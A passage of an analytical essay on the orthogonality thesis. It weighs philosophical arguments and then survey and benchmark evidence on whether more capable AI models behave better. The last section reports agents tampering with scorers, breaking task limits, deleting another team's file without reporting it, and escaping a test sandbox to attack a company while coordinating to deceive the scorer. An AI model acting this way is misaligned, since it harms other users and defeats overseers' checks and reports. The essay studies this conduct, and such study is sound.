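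Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not accept it, because it is false. It could also consider the idea that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, but if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, that idea is false too. This reply treats value as relative to the machine's goal. A moral realist would reject that, so Häggström turns to the Tall Order.

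Dung's reply does not depend on whether moral claims are true. He points out that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at saying what it ought to do and at writing papers on ethics. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to follow its own advice, and normally no motive to change the goal, even though it could. Humans seem to revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Or humans and machines may differ in this respect.

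The dispositional version can use only part of this reply. Dung explains the machine's refusal to change by its final goal, and a system without a final goal lacks that reason to refuse. It may have no interest in keeping its tendencies, so reflection might alter them more easily. The distinction between reasoning well about conduct and acting on the result does carry over. Judging that one's own conduct is bad is a capability, and changing it in response is a propensity. Müller and Cannon's foot soldier may lack the capability, but their general could have the full capability without the propensity, and so continue a siege while understanding that it is starving children.

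Müller and Cannon reject the suggestion that intelligent agents would never reflect on their goals, or would reflect without changing anything. They point out that humans sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly. But this shows only that general intelligence can lead to a change of conduct. To refute the possibility reading, they would need to show that it always does.

### Dai's suggestion about philosophical ability

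In a comment on Armstrong's draft, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different possibility. A machine might be able to improve itself beyond some level only if it has "philosophical ability", roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalize. If this ability also reliably led any machine that had it to conclude that one particular goal is the right one, every machine above that level would have the same goal. Dai didn't claim that this was true, but thought it more probable than Armstrong's estimate of "very unlikely".

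Armstrong asked why anyone should believe this claim, and whether it would sound as plausible with "mathematical" in place of "philosophical". Dai answered that a machine trying to improve itself has to ask which decision theory, or general method for choosing actions, to use. Like the question of which goals to have, this is a question about what one ought to do. Among the minds we know, those that can use philosophy to improve their decision theory also tend to use it to choose their goals. Humans do both, while animals and the narrow AI programs of 2012 did neither. A single ability might explain the pattern, and part of that ability seems to be a dislike of arbitrariness. The "ultimate philosopher" might find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain.

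Another commenter objected that avoiding arbitrary *beliefs* helps an agent get what it wants, but avoiding arbitrary *goals* does not, so an agent with a definite goal would keep it. Dai replied that humans may not have goals in this sense. They have "behavior tendencies" and vaguely worded values, which don't seem strong enough to make people defend them against philosophy. Philosophy may be the only way minds like ours can get real goals.

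Dai's suggestion is more of a problem for the dispositional version than for the original thesis. A paperclip maximizer would have a reason to prevent philosophical reasoning from changing its goal, but a system with only behavioral dispositions might act on whatever conclusions it reached. If so, the upscalability claim would fail above Dai's threshold, because extremely capable systems could not be indifferent to others, even though moderately capable ones could.

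The evidence for Dai's suggestion is thin. The pattern only separates humans from everything else, so any other trait unique to humans would fit it equally well. Dai's conclusion also requires every philosophically able mind to reach the same answer and act on it, but human philosophers don't reliably agree or act on their conclusions. Dai could reply that humans are not yet good enough at philosophy, which is hard to disprove. It seems reasonable to be less confident in the orthogonality thesis for machines far beyond human ability than for an expert chemist, who doesn't need philosophy.

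### Whether the thesis assumes what it needs to prove

The dispositional version may seem to beg the question, because it is exactly what these opponents deny. The construction by cases, for example, relies on the assumption that a system could have all the moral understanding that the tests can detect without any change in its other conduct.

This does not weaken the argument against some opponents. They say that a machine that kept hurting people could not *truly* understand morality. They can say the same about the constructed system, because the construction requires only correct answers. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that can predict with great accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong. The machine would be just as powerful if we refused to call this understanding.

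Other opponents believe that indifference to morality would make a mind worse at something. This is a real disagreement about what is possible, and neither side can settle it by definition. But if these opponents are right, such a mind must fail at some task, and they should be able to name it. Consoling the bereaved is a natural candidate, although a good actor can do that without caring about them.

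Opponents might instead say that an indifferent machine would become kind after enough reflection. Its disposition profile already includes what it would do after reflecting, so they are claiming that every sufficiently capable system has a profile that leads to kindness in the end. This claim is meaningful but very strong. Armstrong points out that designers with immoral aims who suspected that their AI would turn moral would try everything they knew to prevent it, and the claim requires all of them to fail.

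Armstrong also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions, including questions about the consequences of possible actions. A machine with human-level intelligence and a bad goal could propose actions, query the Oracle about their consequences and pick the action that serves the goal best. The combined system would be highly capable without being benevolent. To rule it out, an opponent would have to argue that nobody could build an Oracle, or that any Oracle would refuse to answer such questions or give misleading answers. This argument doesn't assume that a single mind can understand morality and ignore it, because the part that chooses the actions need not understand much about morality.

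### From possible to probable

These arguments support the claim that a capable but indifferent machine is possible. They don't show that a very capable machine will almost certainly be dangerous. People sometimes draw that conclusion because nearly any profile is possible and few are benevolent. It would follow if builders picked a machine at random from all the possible ones, but builders don't choose machines that way.

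Yudkowsky argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. "Some mind has property P" then has that many chances to be true, and "no mind has property P" has that many chances to be false. This argument, which he calls "exceptionally generic", supports claims about what can exist, but it supports the possibility of kind machines as much as cruel ones. It gives no probability for either, so using it to conclude that either is likely would be a mistake.

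The probability that an intelligent system is benevolent depends on how people build and select it. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 candidate systems are benevolent, and that 95% of the benevolent ones and 10% of the others pass a given test. If the builders keep only the systems that pass three independent tests like this one, an average of 8.6 benevolent systems and 1 other will remain, so about 90% of the survivors will be benevolent. But if the other 990 recognize the tests and behave well during them, nearly all the survivors will be dangerous, even though the proportion of benevolent candidates is the same.

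Armstrong's draft allows for this in its closing "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which says that *as far as we know now*, people could build superintelligent AIs with more or less any goals. He expected this version to narrow as people learned how AI would work in practice, and to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first superintelligence, because the likely result would be either the goals the designers wanted or certain specific errors.

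Some evidence about likelihood comes from humans. Bentham's Bulldog quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. If intelligence and decency go together in humans, that is a reason to expect something similar in machines that resemble humans closely enough. It doesn't count against the possibility reading, which is compatible with any correlation that has exceptions.

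Dung offers some engineering evidence on the other side. Reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximizing almost any reward that is not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of playing as their designers intended. He leaves open whether the same holds for systems that can do a wide range of difficult tasks. He also notes an argument that systems trained only on labeled examples cannot have goals, in which case his reasoning might not apply to them. The dispositional version would apply, because such systems still behave in some way. Whether training or evolution tends to produce particular values along with intelligence, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, depends on how working systems develop.

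Uncertainty about metaethics doesn't remove the risk. Häggström argues that a chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. Bentham's Bulldog, who takes the opposite side on orthogonality, similarly argues that someone who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone should drop to about 50% if they find the case against orthogonality plausible.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

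In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether ordinary people infer morality from intelligence. They ran nine preregistered experiments, four of them pilots, with about 3,900 participants in the United Kingdom.

In one experiment, 695 people read that experts had found either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. People who read that the subject was highly intelligent also rated the subject as more moral. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.11, meaning the description accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings left unexplained by other factors in the experiment. In another experiment, 739 people rated a subject who was low in one of the traits, then read that a breakthrough had drastically raised it. When the breakthrough raised intelligence, morality ratings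 also rose, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

These participants might have meant only that a cleverer machine would *know* more about morality. Myers and Everett therefore told 353 new participants to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms, and moral motivation, which covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. High intelligence had a very large effect on ratings of competence (0.50), but it also raised ratings of motivation (0.16). In an experiment with 362 people, a breakthrough made the subject more intelligent, and ratings of moral motivation rose for both the AI (d = 1.07) and Tom (d = 0.56). The statistic d measures the size of a change relative to how much it varies between people, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

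In the last experiment, 365 people judged directly how the breakthrough would change each trait, and they could answer that it would stay the same. On average, they expected the AI's moral motivation to increase (d = 0.92), though by less than its moral competence (d = 1.25). They also expected it to become more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). Ratings of danger were less consistent across the nine experiments, and sometimes fell or stayed the same when an AI became more intelligent.

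The participants read short descriptions of imaginary agents, so we can't be sure that they would make the same judgments about a machine they had used. They may also have assumed that the AI's developers would make it ethical. Myers and Everett think this explanation is less likely, because the stories mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence and because people made the same inference about Tom.

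We can't tell from the answers whether people think intelligence guarantees good motives or only makes them more likely. The dispositional version contradicts only the first belief, but the second could also cause problems. Myers and Everett argue that today's more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better largely because developers work hard to make them do so. If people credit the models' intelligence instead, they may see less need for that work.

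## Whether intelligence and dispositions can be separated inside a working system

A capable but indifferent machine could be possible and still be much harder to build than a capable, kind one. That would contradict the dispositional counterpart of Yudkowsky's strong form, according to which combining a capability with a dispositional profile need add no difficulty beyond that of producing each separately. Whether this counterpart is true depends on how the system works inside.

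### Planners and learned policies

Intelligence and dispositions are most plausibly separable in something like a satellite navigation program. The program has a map, a search procedure that proposes routes, and a utility function that scores them, usually by travel time. A programmer who wants scenic routes can change the scoring and leave the map and the search alone. Adding or removing a penalty for driving past schools at the end of the school day also changes how considerate the program's routes are without affecting how well it can use the map.

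Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is Expensive*, points out that many learning systems have no such division. Training can produce a policy that maps situations directly to actions, without predicting consequences and scoring them. Similarly, a commuter who has driven to the same office for ten years turns left at the church without thinking. That habit contains both knowledge of the roads and the aim of reaching the office. If the office moves, the commuter has to learn a new habit, whereas the navigation program needs only a new address. In the same way, a policy learned for one reward may do very badly under another.

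People build such systems because planning takes a lot of computation. A planner that chooses among 10 actions and looks six steps ahead has a million sequences to consider before each move, while a learned policy runs its network once. The learned policy also saves computation by ignoring features of the world that don't affect its reward and by exploiting patterns that recur in its task. Millidge connects this to the "no free lunch" theorems, roughly the result that no method is best for every problem. A system that could serve any goal equally well would have to keep much information that is irrelevant to its current goal.

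Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals. The argument about difficulty concerns runtime, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about design. Suppose a company trains a timid driving network and an aggressive one from scratch, and each takes a month. Retraining either one to behave like the other might take another month, so neither would have much orthogonality at runtime. But the aggressive network took no longer to train than the timid one, so this pair fits the reading of the thesis on which one disposition is no harder to build than another.

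Still, the argument removes the easiest reason for believing that reading. We can see that new scoring leaves the navigation program's skill intact, but with a learned policy we have to train the combination to find out. The earlier rule π(h) = S(h, A(h)), in which one body of skill serves whatever aim the profile selects, also needs some flexibility at runtime, but only over the aims in that profile. Language models seem to have a fair amount of this flexibility. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues usually moved a model's propensities by changing its standing instructions, without retraining. A reader of Millidge's post suggested that such models can pursue only goals that are plausible given their training data, which means roughly any goal a human might have.

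### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs and values. *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and a "diagonality thesis", inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor takes a position between the two, that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't give every agent the same ones.

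Part of the case is that a change in values can cancel the effect of a change in beliefs on an agent's choices. The walker from earlier put the chance of rain at 60%, so taking the umbrella (worth 5 in any weather) beat leaving it (worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry) by 5 to 4. A second walker gives rain twice as much weight relative to dry weather, which makes its probability 75%, but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. For this walker, taking the umbrella is worth 0.75 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.125, and leaving it is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Both totals are 0.625 times the first walker's, and Taylor proves that such a trade never changes which option is better. Since nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor finds it unlikely that values are.

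This argument doesn't apply to the dispositional version. The two walkers carry umbrellas under the same conditions, so they have the same disposition, and we don't need to decide whether it comes from pessimism or from indifference to getting wet. A defender of the dispositional version still has to answer Taylor's other arguments, which concern how an agent changes as it gets smarter.

One of them uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are never proved or refuted, and the market can end up giving these almost any probability. These probabilities resemble values in that further thought doesn't force one answer. But they don't stay fixed, because the market keeps adjusting them along the way to fit its other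 probabilities. Taylor suspects that an advanced mind's values would behave much the same way.

Another argument is that people express values in terms of what they think exists, and learning changes what they think exists. A worm has no concept of a paperclip, and a mind that described everything in terms of quantum fields would have to work out which patterns counted as one. Taylor has examined attempts to translate old values into new concepts and finds them unsatisfying. The same problem arises for dispositions. Suppose a company trains a system never to reveal anyone's home address, and the system later learns to locate a house from the shadows in a photograph. Its training didn't determine whether it should treat the photograph as an address. The company therefore has more to specify as the system becomes more capable. A system indifferent to privacy needs no such specification, so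 in this case indifference may be easier to preserve than consideration.

Taylor also argues from program length. Taylor reads the strong form as saying that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the shortest program for its intelligence plus the shortest program for its goal. But a goal may reuse concepts that the intelligence already needs. If the intelligence takes 1,000 kilobytes and the goal takes 50 on its own but only 10 when it reuses those concepts, the agent takes 1,010 kilobytes instead of 1,050. Taylor is right that this makes some combinations more natural than others. But it doesn't refute the reading on which combining an intelligence with a goal adds no extra difficulty. To refute that, the combined program would have to be longer than the two separate programs put together.

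A better candidate for such a burden is an optimization daemon, a process inside a system that starts to pursue its own ends and takes over. Taylor argues that designs with a simple division between beliefs and values tend to produce daemons when they get enough computing power. If so, anyone who wanted to keep a chosen set of values in place would also have to build in protection against daemons, such as the "immune system" that one commenter was confident engineers could design.

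*Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* adds that an agent is always smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to compress what it knows and leave some concepts out. What it understands therefore depends partly on what it is trying to do. For example, a botanist and a burglar can walk through the same garden and learn different things. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis usually reply that Yudkowsky's strong form already allows for this, since it includes the complexity of a goal's concepts in the goal's tractability.

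Taylor denies that obliqueness makes superintelligent machines morally good, and does not say what values they would end up with. When asked for a number, Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from perfect convergence, but admits that it is unclear what the number would measure. The commenter who hoped for an immune system puts the angle closer to 60 degrees, and argues that the weak form still holds because some path of learning should lead an arbitrarily intelligent agent to any coherent goal that it can state in realistic terms. That seems right to me. Taylor's arguments cast some doubt on the weak form, but they are mainly about which combinations of intelligence and values are natural.

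### Practices instead of goals

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer rejects the picture of an agent with final goals, arguing that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them. In his view, people act rationally when their actions fit a practice, such as mathematics, friendship or theater. He defines a practice, a term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, as a self-sustaining and self-developing network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources for acting.

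Grietzer's main example is a research mathematician. Terence Tao has written that the best mathematics is part of a larger story and tends to lead to more good mathematics of many kinds. We could describe the mathematician as having the goal of producing as much excellent mathematics as possible, with today's proof as a means to it. Grietzer finds this artificial, because the most excellent mathematics she could do today is ordinarily also what will do most for mathematics in future, so she doesn't need to separate the means from the end. He allows for freak exceptions, such as a billionaire promising $100 billion to mathematical research if a famous mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics to do, but not the most excellent.

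Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty tries to make herself and others more honest, but she does it honestly. By contrast, scientists who wanted only to maximize belief in the truth might resort to propaganda, bribery and fraud. His more formal rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

f(how honest a is) + g(how much honesty to expect from the agent's later actions, given a)

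Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can reach 10 and g can reach 2. A candid answer that scores 9 now and 1 for the future gets a total of 10. A lie that would secure the agent's honesty forever might score 1 now and 2 for the future, for a total of 3. No amount of future honesty can make up the difference. The agent will still accept small sacrifices. A slightly guarded answer that scores 8.5 now and 1.8 for the future gets 10.3, so it beats the candid one.

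This rule looks like a utility function, and Grietzer concedes in his notes that anyone can rewrite any policy as one, as Shah's construction does. He replies that such a function would look unnatural because it has to mix actions with outcomes, but his essay is still not a counterexample to the most permissive utility-function version of the thesis.

A mathematician's sense of which problems are worth pursuing is part of both her skill and what she cares about. If she stopped caring whether mathematics was any good, she could still check proofs, but she would probably choose worse problems. This suggests that engineers may not always be able to swap an agent's values and keep its skill, which counts against the no-extra-cost reading for dispositions inside a practice. The possibility reading is unaffected because it already makes an exception for dispositions that are part of a capability.

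Dispositions outside the practice, such as benevolence toward people who don't do mathematics, are a separate question. Grietzer suggests that a practice may have natural boundaries. If so, an AI devoted to promoting mathematics mathematically would try to influence the future only by contributing excellent work, so it would not seize the planet to get more computing power. He calls the prospects "good, but not simple". A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines, and it is unclear which of these are part of doing mathematics. An AI might open a programming console, search for new papers, or harvest the Earth for computing power, and Grietzer doesn't claim to know exactly where the boundary falls.

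Grietzer proposes separate "support practices" for getting resources and maintaining the conditions that a practice needs. These have the same weakness. An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat its clients with perfect tact while stripping the Earth of resources to become a better therapist. Grietzer answers that an AI also needs virtues such as kindness and honesty, which he treats as practices that apply to everything an agent does. An engineer would have to train these virtues in addition to mathematics, so an AI could still be an excellent mathematician without them.

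Grietzer thinks such virtues have an advantage in training. Kind acts tend to make further kindness easier, so a learning process that rewards what works could reinforce the habit. But he accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves, as when bullied apprentices become bullying masters. He also says that this kind of training works only if a system can keep improving at a virtue and at every capability it needs at the same time. He writes that the most effective engineering manager may be ruthless, but that a nice manager can keep getting more effective without becoming less nice. The dispositional version of the thesis also implies this about nice managers, while allowing for ruthless ones. The coupling Grietzer describes therefore favors whatever practice the agent has, and it favors benevolence only if that practice is something like kindness.

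A commenter on The Gradient's newsletter asked what excellence would be for a machine. If the nature of a machine is to optimize, Grietzer's formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer needs to explain what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The commenter added that training machines in human virtues imposes an outside standard on them, which is what Grietzer warns against in science. He could answer that a network trained on human writing learns human practices before it could have any of its own, but that answer would apply only to language models, not to machines in general.

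### Selection for intelligence

The pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace, in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist among all possible minds. The essay disputes the expectation that a machine would keep such a goal through realistic training, self-modification and competition.

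The machine would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changed, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It would also have to defend itself against rivals that pursued greater capability for its own sake and so didn't have this burden. Suppose the burden makes a paperclip maximizer grow 1% less than a rival in each round of competition, and the two start with equal resources. After 10 rounds the maximizer still has about 47% of the total, but after 500 it has less than 1%. lumpenspace follows Land in concluding that drives usually called instrumental, such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, become ends in themselves, and that intelligence is the highest of these ends. Human history offers some weak evidence for this, since an urge to explore the next valley has turned into a project to map the cosmic microwave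 background.

Several people replied that this doesn't address the thesis. One argued that even the strong form is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and that the claim that every goal is equally likely to emerge from a competition is trivially false. Others pointed out that researchers who worry about AI already believe that preserving a goal takes careful effort. Another said that a machine could notice that its goal was an accident of training and not mind, just as people know that evolution gave them their values and still care about those values. Someone also observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. lumpenspace answered that a much larger gain in intelligence might have a much larger effect.

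These replies defend the possibility reading, which lumpenspace never attacked. The burden of translation could still count against the no-extra-difficulty reading if it is real and exceeds the ordinary difficulty of having a complicated goal, but nobody has measured it. In the rest of the argument, lumpenspace predicts which systems will survive, so that part concerns the statistical reading.

How long the competition lasts also matters. A machine with a stupid goal might win early and then suppress every rival, a possibility lumpenspace calls "the real crux". lumpenspace argues in the essay that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which reward further intelligence. That may be so, but a machine can keep getting more intelligent in order to protect its paperclips. Another commenter questioned whether competition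 favors intelligence at all, because ants have done very well without much of it. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing to rule the world, and that beings that were could wipe them out by changing their environment.

In this argument, selection favors intelligence, and lumpenspace says the result might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive". If caring about others makes a system grow 1% less per round, and nobody rewards it for caring, kindness disappears as fast as a drive to make paperclips with the same growth penalty.

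### Values learned along with knowledge

Francis Heylighen expects a much friendlier result in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which extends his argument about evolved intelligence from organisms to language models. An agent that tried to consider every possible course of action before choosing one would never finish, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem. A chess game with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Organisms get around the problem because their values direct their attention to what matters. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without working out everything that might follow from eating it.

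Heylighen argues that language models also avoid the problem, because they learn which continuations of a text are plausible, and the people who wrote their training texts had values as well as knowledge. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write. A model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production may propose new materials, but Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, and that they give ethical answers by default.

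This is the first coupling that favors ordinary human ethics. It implies that a network trained on human text picks up familiar values as it learns, while alien values would take extra work. I find it plausible that a paperclip maximizer's values would take extra work, but the claim is much less convincing for ordinary human vices.

Human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and the memoirs of tyrants, so a model that predicts all of it well has to predict both cruel and kind people. Heylighen himself says that developers must teach models to refuse harmful requests, and that users can sometimes get around this training. Users could not do this if a model's knowledge and ethics were inseparable.

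Solving the frame problem doesn't require good values either. A chess program beats every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because it estimates which positions are promising, and these estimates have nothing to do with ethics. An agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but a poisoner and a doctor treating the victim will find many of the same facts about a poison relevant. To rule out the indifferent chemist, Heylighen would need to show that only benevolent standards of relevance work, and his examples show only that an agent needs some standard.

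Heylighen and lumpenspace reach different conclusions partly because they consider different kinds of selection. lumpenspace imagines machines that compete for resources. Heylighen points out that people select today's AI systems for usefulness, so the systems have no evolved drive to dominate. He also recognizes that this pressure makes them sycophantic, and that some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions and even suicide. A chatbot that gets better at working out what its user wants to hear is more capable, but it may also be more dangerous to a user who is losing touch with reality.

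## What current AI models show about capability and conduct

The statistical reading of the dispositional version says that capability and conduct do not correlate among the systems people have built. If intelligence instead made machines benevolent, the most capable models on sale should behave best, and equally capable ones should behave about equally well. Testers now publish enough figures for a rough check. Other researchers have retrained single models to find out which dispositions change together, and whether capability changes with them.

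### Equally capable models that behave differently

In December 2026 the company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its safety tests on AI models. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the program that scores the agent, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Such cheating has some bearing on benevolence, since the agent harmed another team to finish its own task.

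Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, measures capability with an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 61 |
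| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 57 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 1638 on one component of the index |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 41 on the previous version of the index |

Astra's score is its predecessor's 57 plus the 5-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Neon's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The two models are about a point apart in capability, but Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. Fable, the most capable model, cheated more than Sol, the least capable of the five with comparable scores. Across those five, the correlation between capability and cheating is about 0.23, but five models are far too few to establish that more capable models cheat slightly more.

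The cheating rates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the difference between its 4.1% and Neon's 8.0% may be due to chance. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between any of these models and the last two in the table.

Grok 4.7 is the more informative of those two because it seems to be a strong model. It scored 1638 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks that makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that this put it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 1609 and led the whole index at the time. Gemini 4 Neon later reached 1700, so Grok falls between two Gemini 4 models on this test. Grok cheated in half its runs, while no Gemini 4 model cheated in more than 19.5%. A rating on one kind of work isn't a full measure of capability, but Grok's results are hard to reconcile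 with the idea that ability brings good conduct.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points below Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which tied at 53 on the company's index in September. A month later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 while GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and two models that look equally capable on one set of tests may not look equal on another.

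Flash's weakness could explain part of its cheating, since an agent that can finish a task honestly has little reason to cheat. Suppose two agents both cheat on half the tasks they can't do honestly, and never on the others. If one can do 90% of the tasks honestly, it cheats in 5% of runs. If the other can do only 40%, it cheats in 30%. The second agent cheats six times as often, although both respond the same way to tasks they can't do honestly. This explanation works less well for Neon and Astra, which are almost equally capable, unless Gray Swan's scenarios happened to be much harder for one of them.

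The comparison is also complicated by how much computation a model spends on a task, which users can adjust. In October, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. The capability scores in the table are for models at or near their highest settings. A model may cheat more at one setting than at another, so a careful study would measure capability and conduct in the same runs.

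### Correlations across many models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *Safetywashing* to find out whether safety benchmarks really measure something else. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one number. This number is the weighted total that captures the most variation between models, in this case about 75%. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this number.

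More capable models did much better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. The correlation between capability and score was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which asks models to judge whether described acts are wrong, and about as high for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. More capable models did not show the same improvement on MACHIAVELLI, which counts how often an agent deceives, harms or seeks power over other characters in text adventure games.

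These results fit the distinction between moral judgment and moral conduct. ETHICS mainly tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, which is a capability, so scores rise with other capabilities, as expected. MACHIAVELLI tests what an agent does when harming others would help it win. The study therefore supports the first premise of the argument from intelligence to benevolence, that intelligence brings knowledge of right and wrong, at least if knowledge means answering moral questions correctly. It doesn't support the conclusion. But the models in the study are now old and were far less capable than those in Gray Swan's test.

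*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is a more recent comparison, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Models had to hack through a simulated computer system to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, while staying within stated limits. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. Another language model checked the records of each attempt for cheating. It could miss some, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

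Every model attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI found no clear trend in attempted cheating as capability increased, and no correlation across developers between greater capability and more attempted cheating. This confirms the statistical reading about as directly as one could expect from a single kind of task. It does not cover conduct toward vulnerable people, or work where nobody has told the model to hack anything.

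Gray Swan's results look somewhat different beyond the strongest models. Across all 20 models, the more capable ones seem likely to have cheated less. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models held the top five places on the Intelligence Index when its current version came out. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and open-weight models generally score well below the leaders on capability. If the more capable models did cheat less, that would count against the statistical reading for this kind of conduct and match what believers in benevolent intelligence expect.

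The two sets of results disagree, possibly because the tasks differed or because AISI examined an earlier generation of models. Either way, a correlation found on one benchmark could easily fail to appear on another.

AISI also found cases in the models' written reasoning where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, as AISI notes, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behavior. Still, these cases look much more like the philosophy professor who understands ethics and ignores it than like a mind that can't recognize wrongdoing without being moved to avoid it.

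### How developers' effort confounds the comparison

None of these correlations isolates the effect of intelligence on conduct, because developers work on both. The companies with the most money and the best researchers can make their models more capable and also train them not to cheat. If they do both, capability and honesty will be correlated even if neither affects the other. AISI similarly concludes from its own figures that the details of training, including training meant to improve conduct, substantially shape how much a model cheats.

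A lack of correlation is equally hard to interpret. Suppose greater capability makes models cheat more, and three successive models from one company would cheat in 10%, 20% and 40% of runs if the company did nothing to prevent it. If the company halves the second model's rate and cuts the third's to a quarter, all three will cheat in 10% of runs. An outsider would find no correlation between capability and cheating, even though capability had a strong effect that the company had to work harder to offset in each new model.

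The confound remains when we compare models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models, with rates from 8.0% to 19.5%, also did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer models may cheat less because they are more intelligent, or because their developers trained harder against cheating. AI companies had a growing reason to do so. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages about ways to deceive the test's scorer.

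To separate the effect of capability from the effect of training in conduct, a researcher would have to train a series of models that differed in capability but received the same conduct training. "The same training" is hard to define, because a more capable model may learn more from the same examples. Until someone does this, buyers can use the figures to see which models cheat less, but nobody can use them to predict how a more intelligent model would behave if no one had tried to make it honest.

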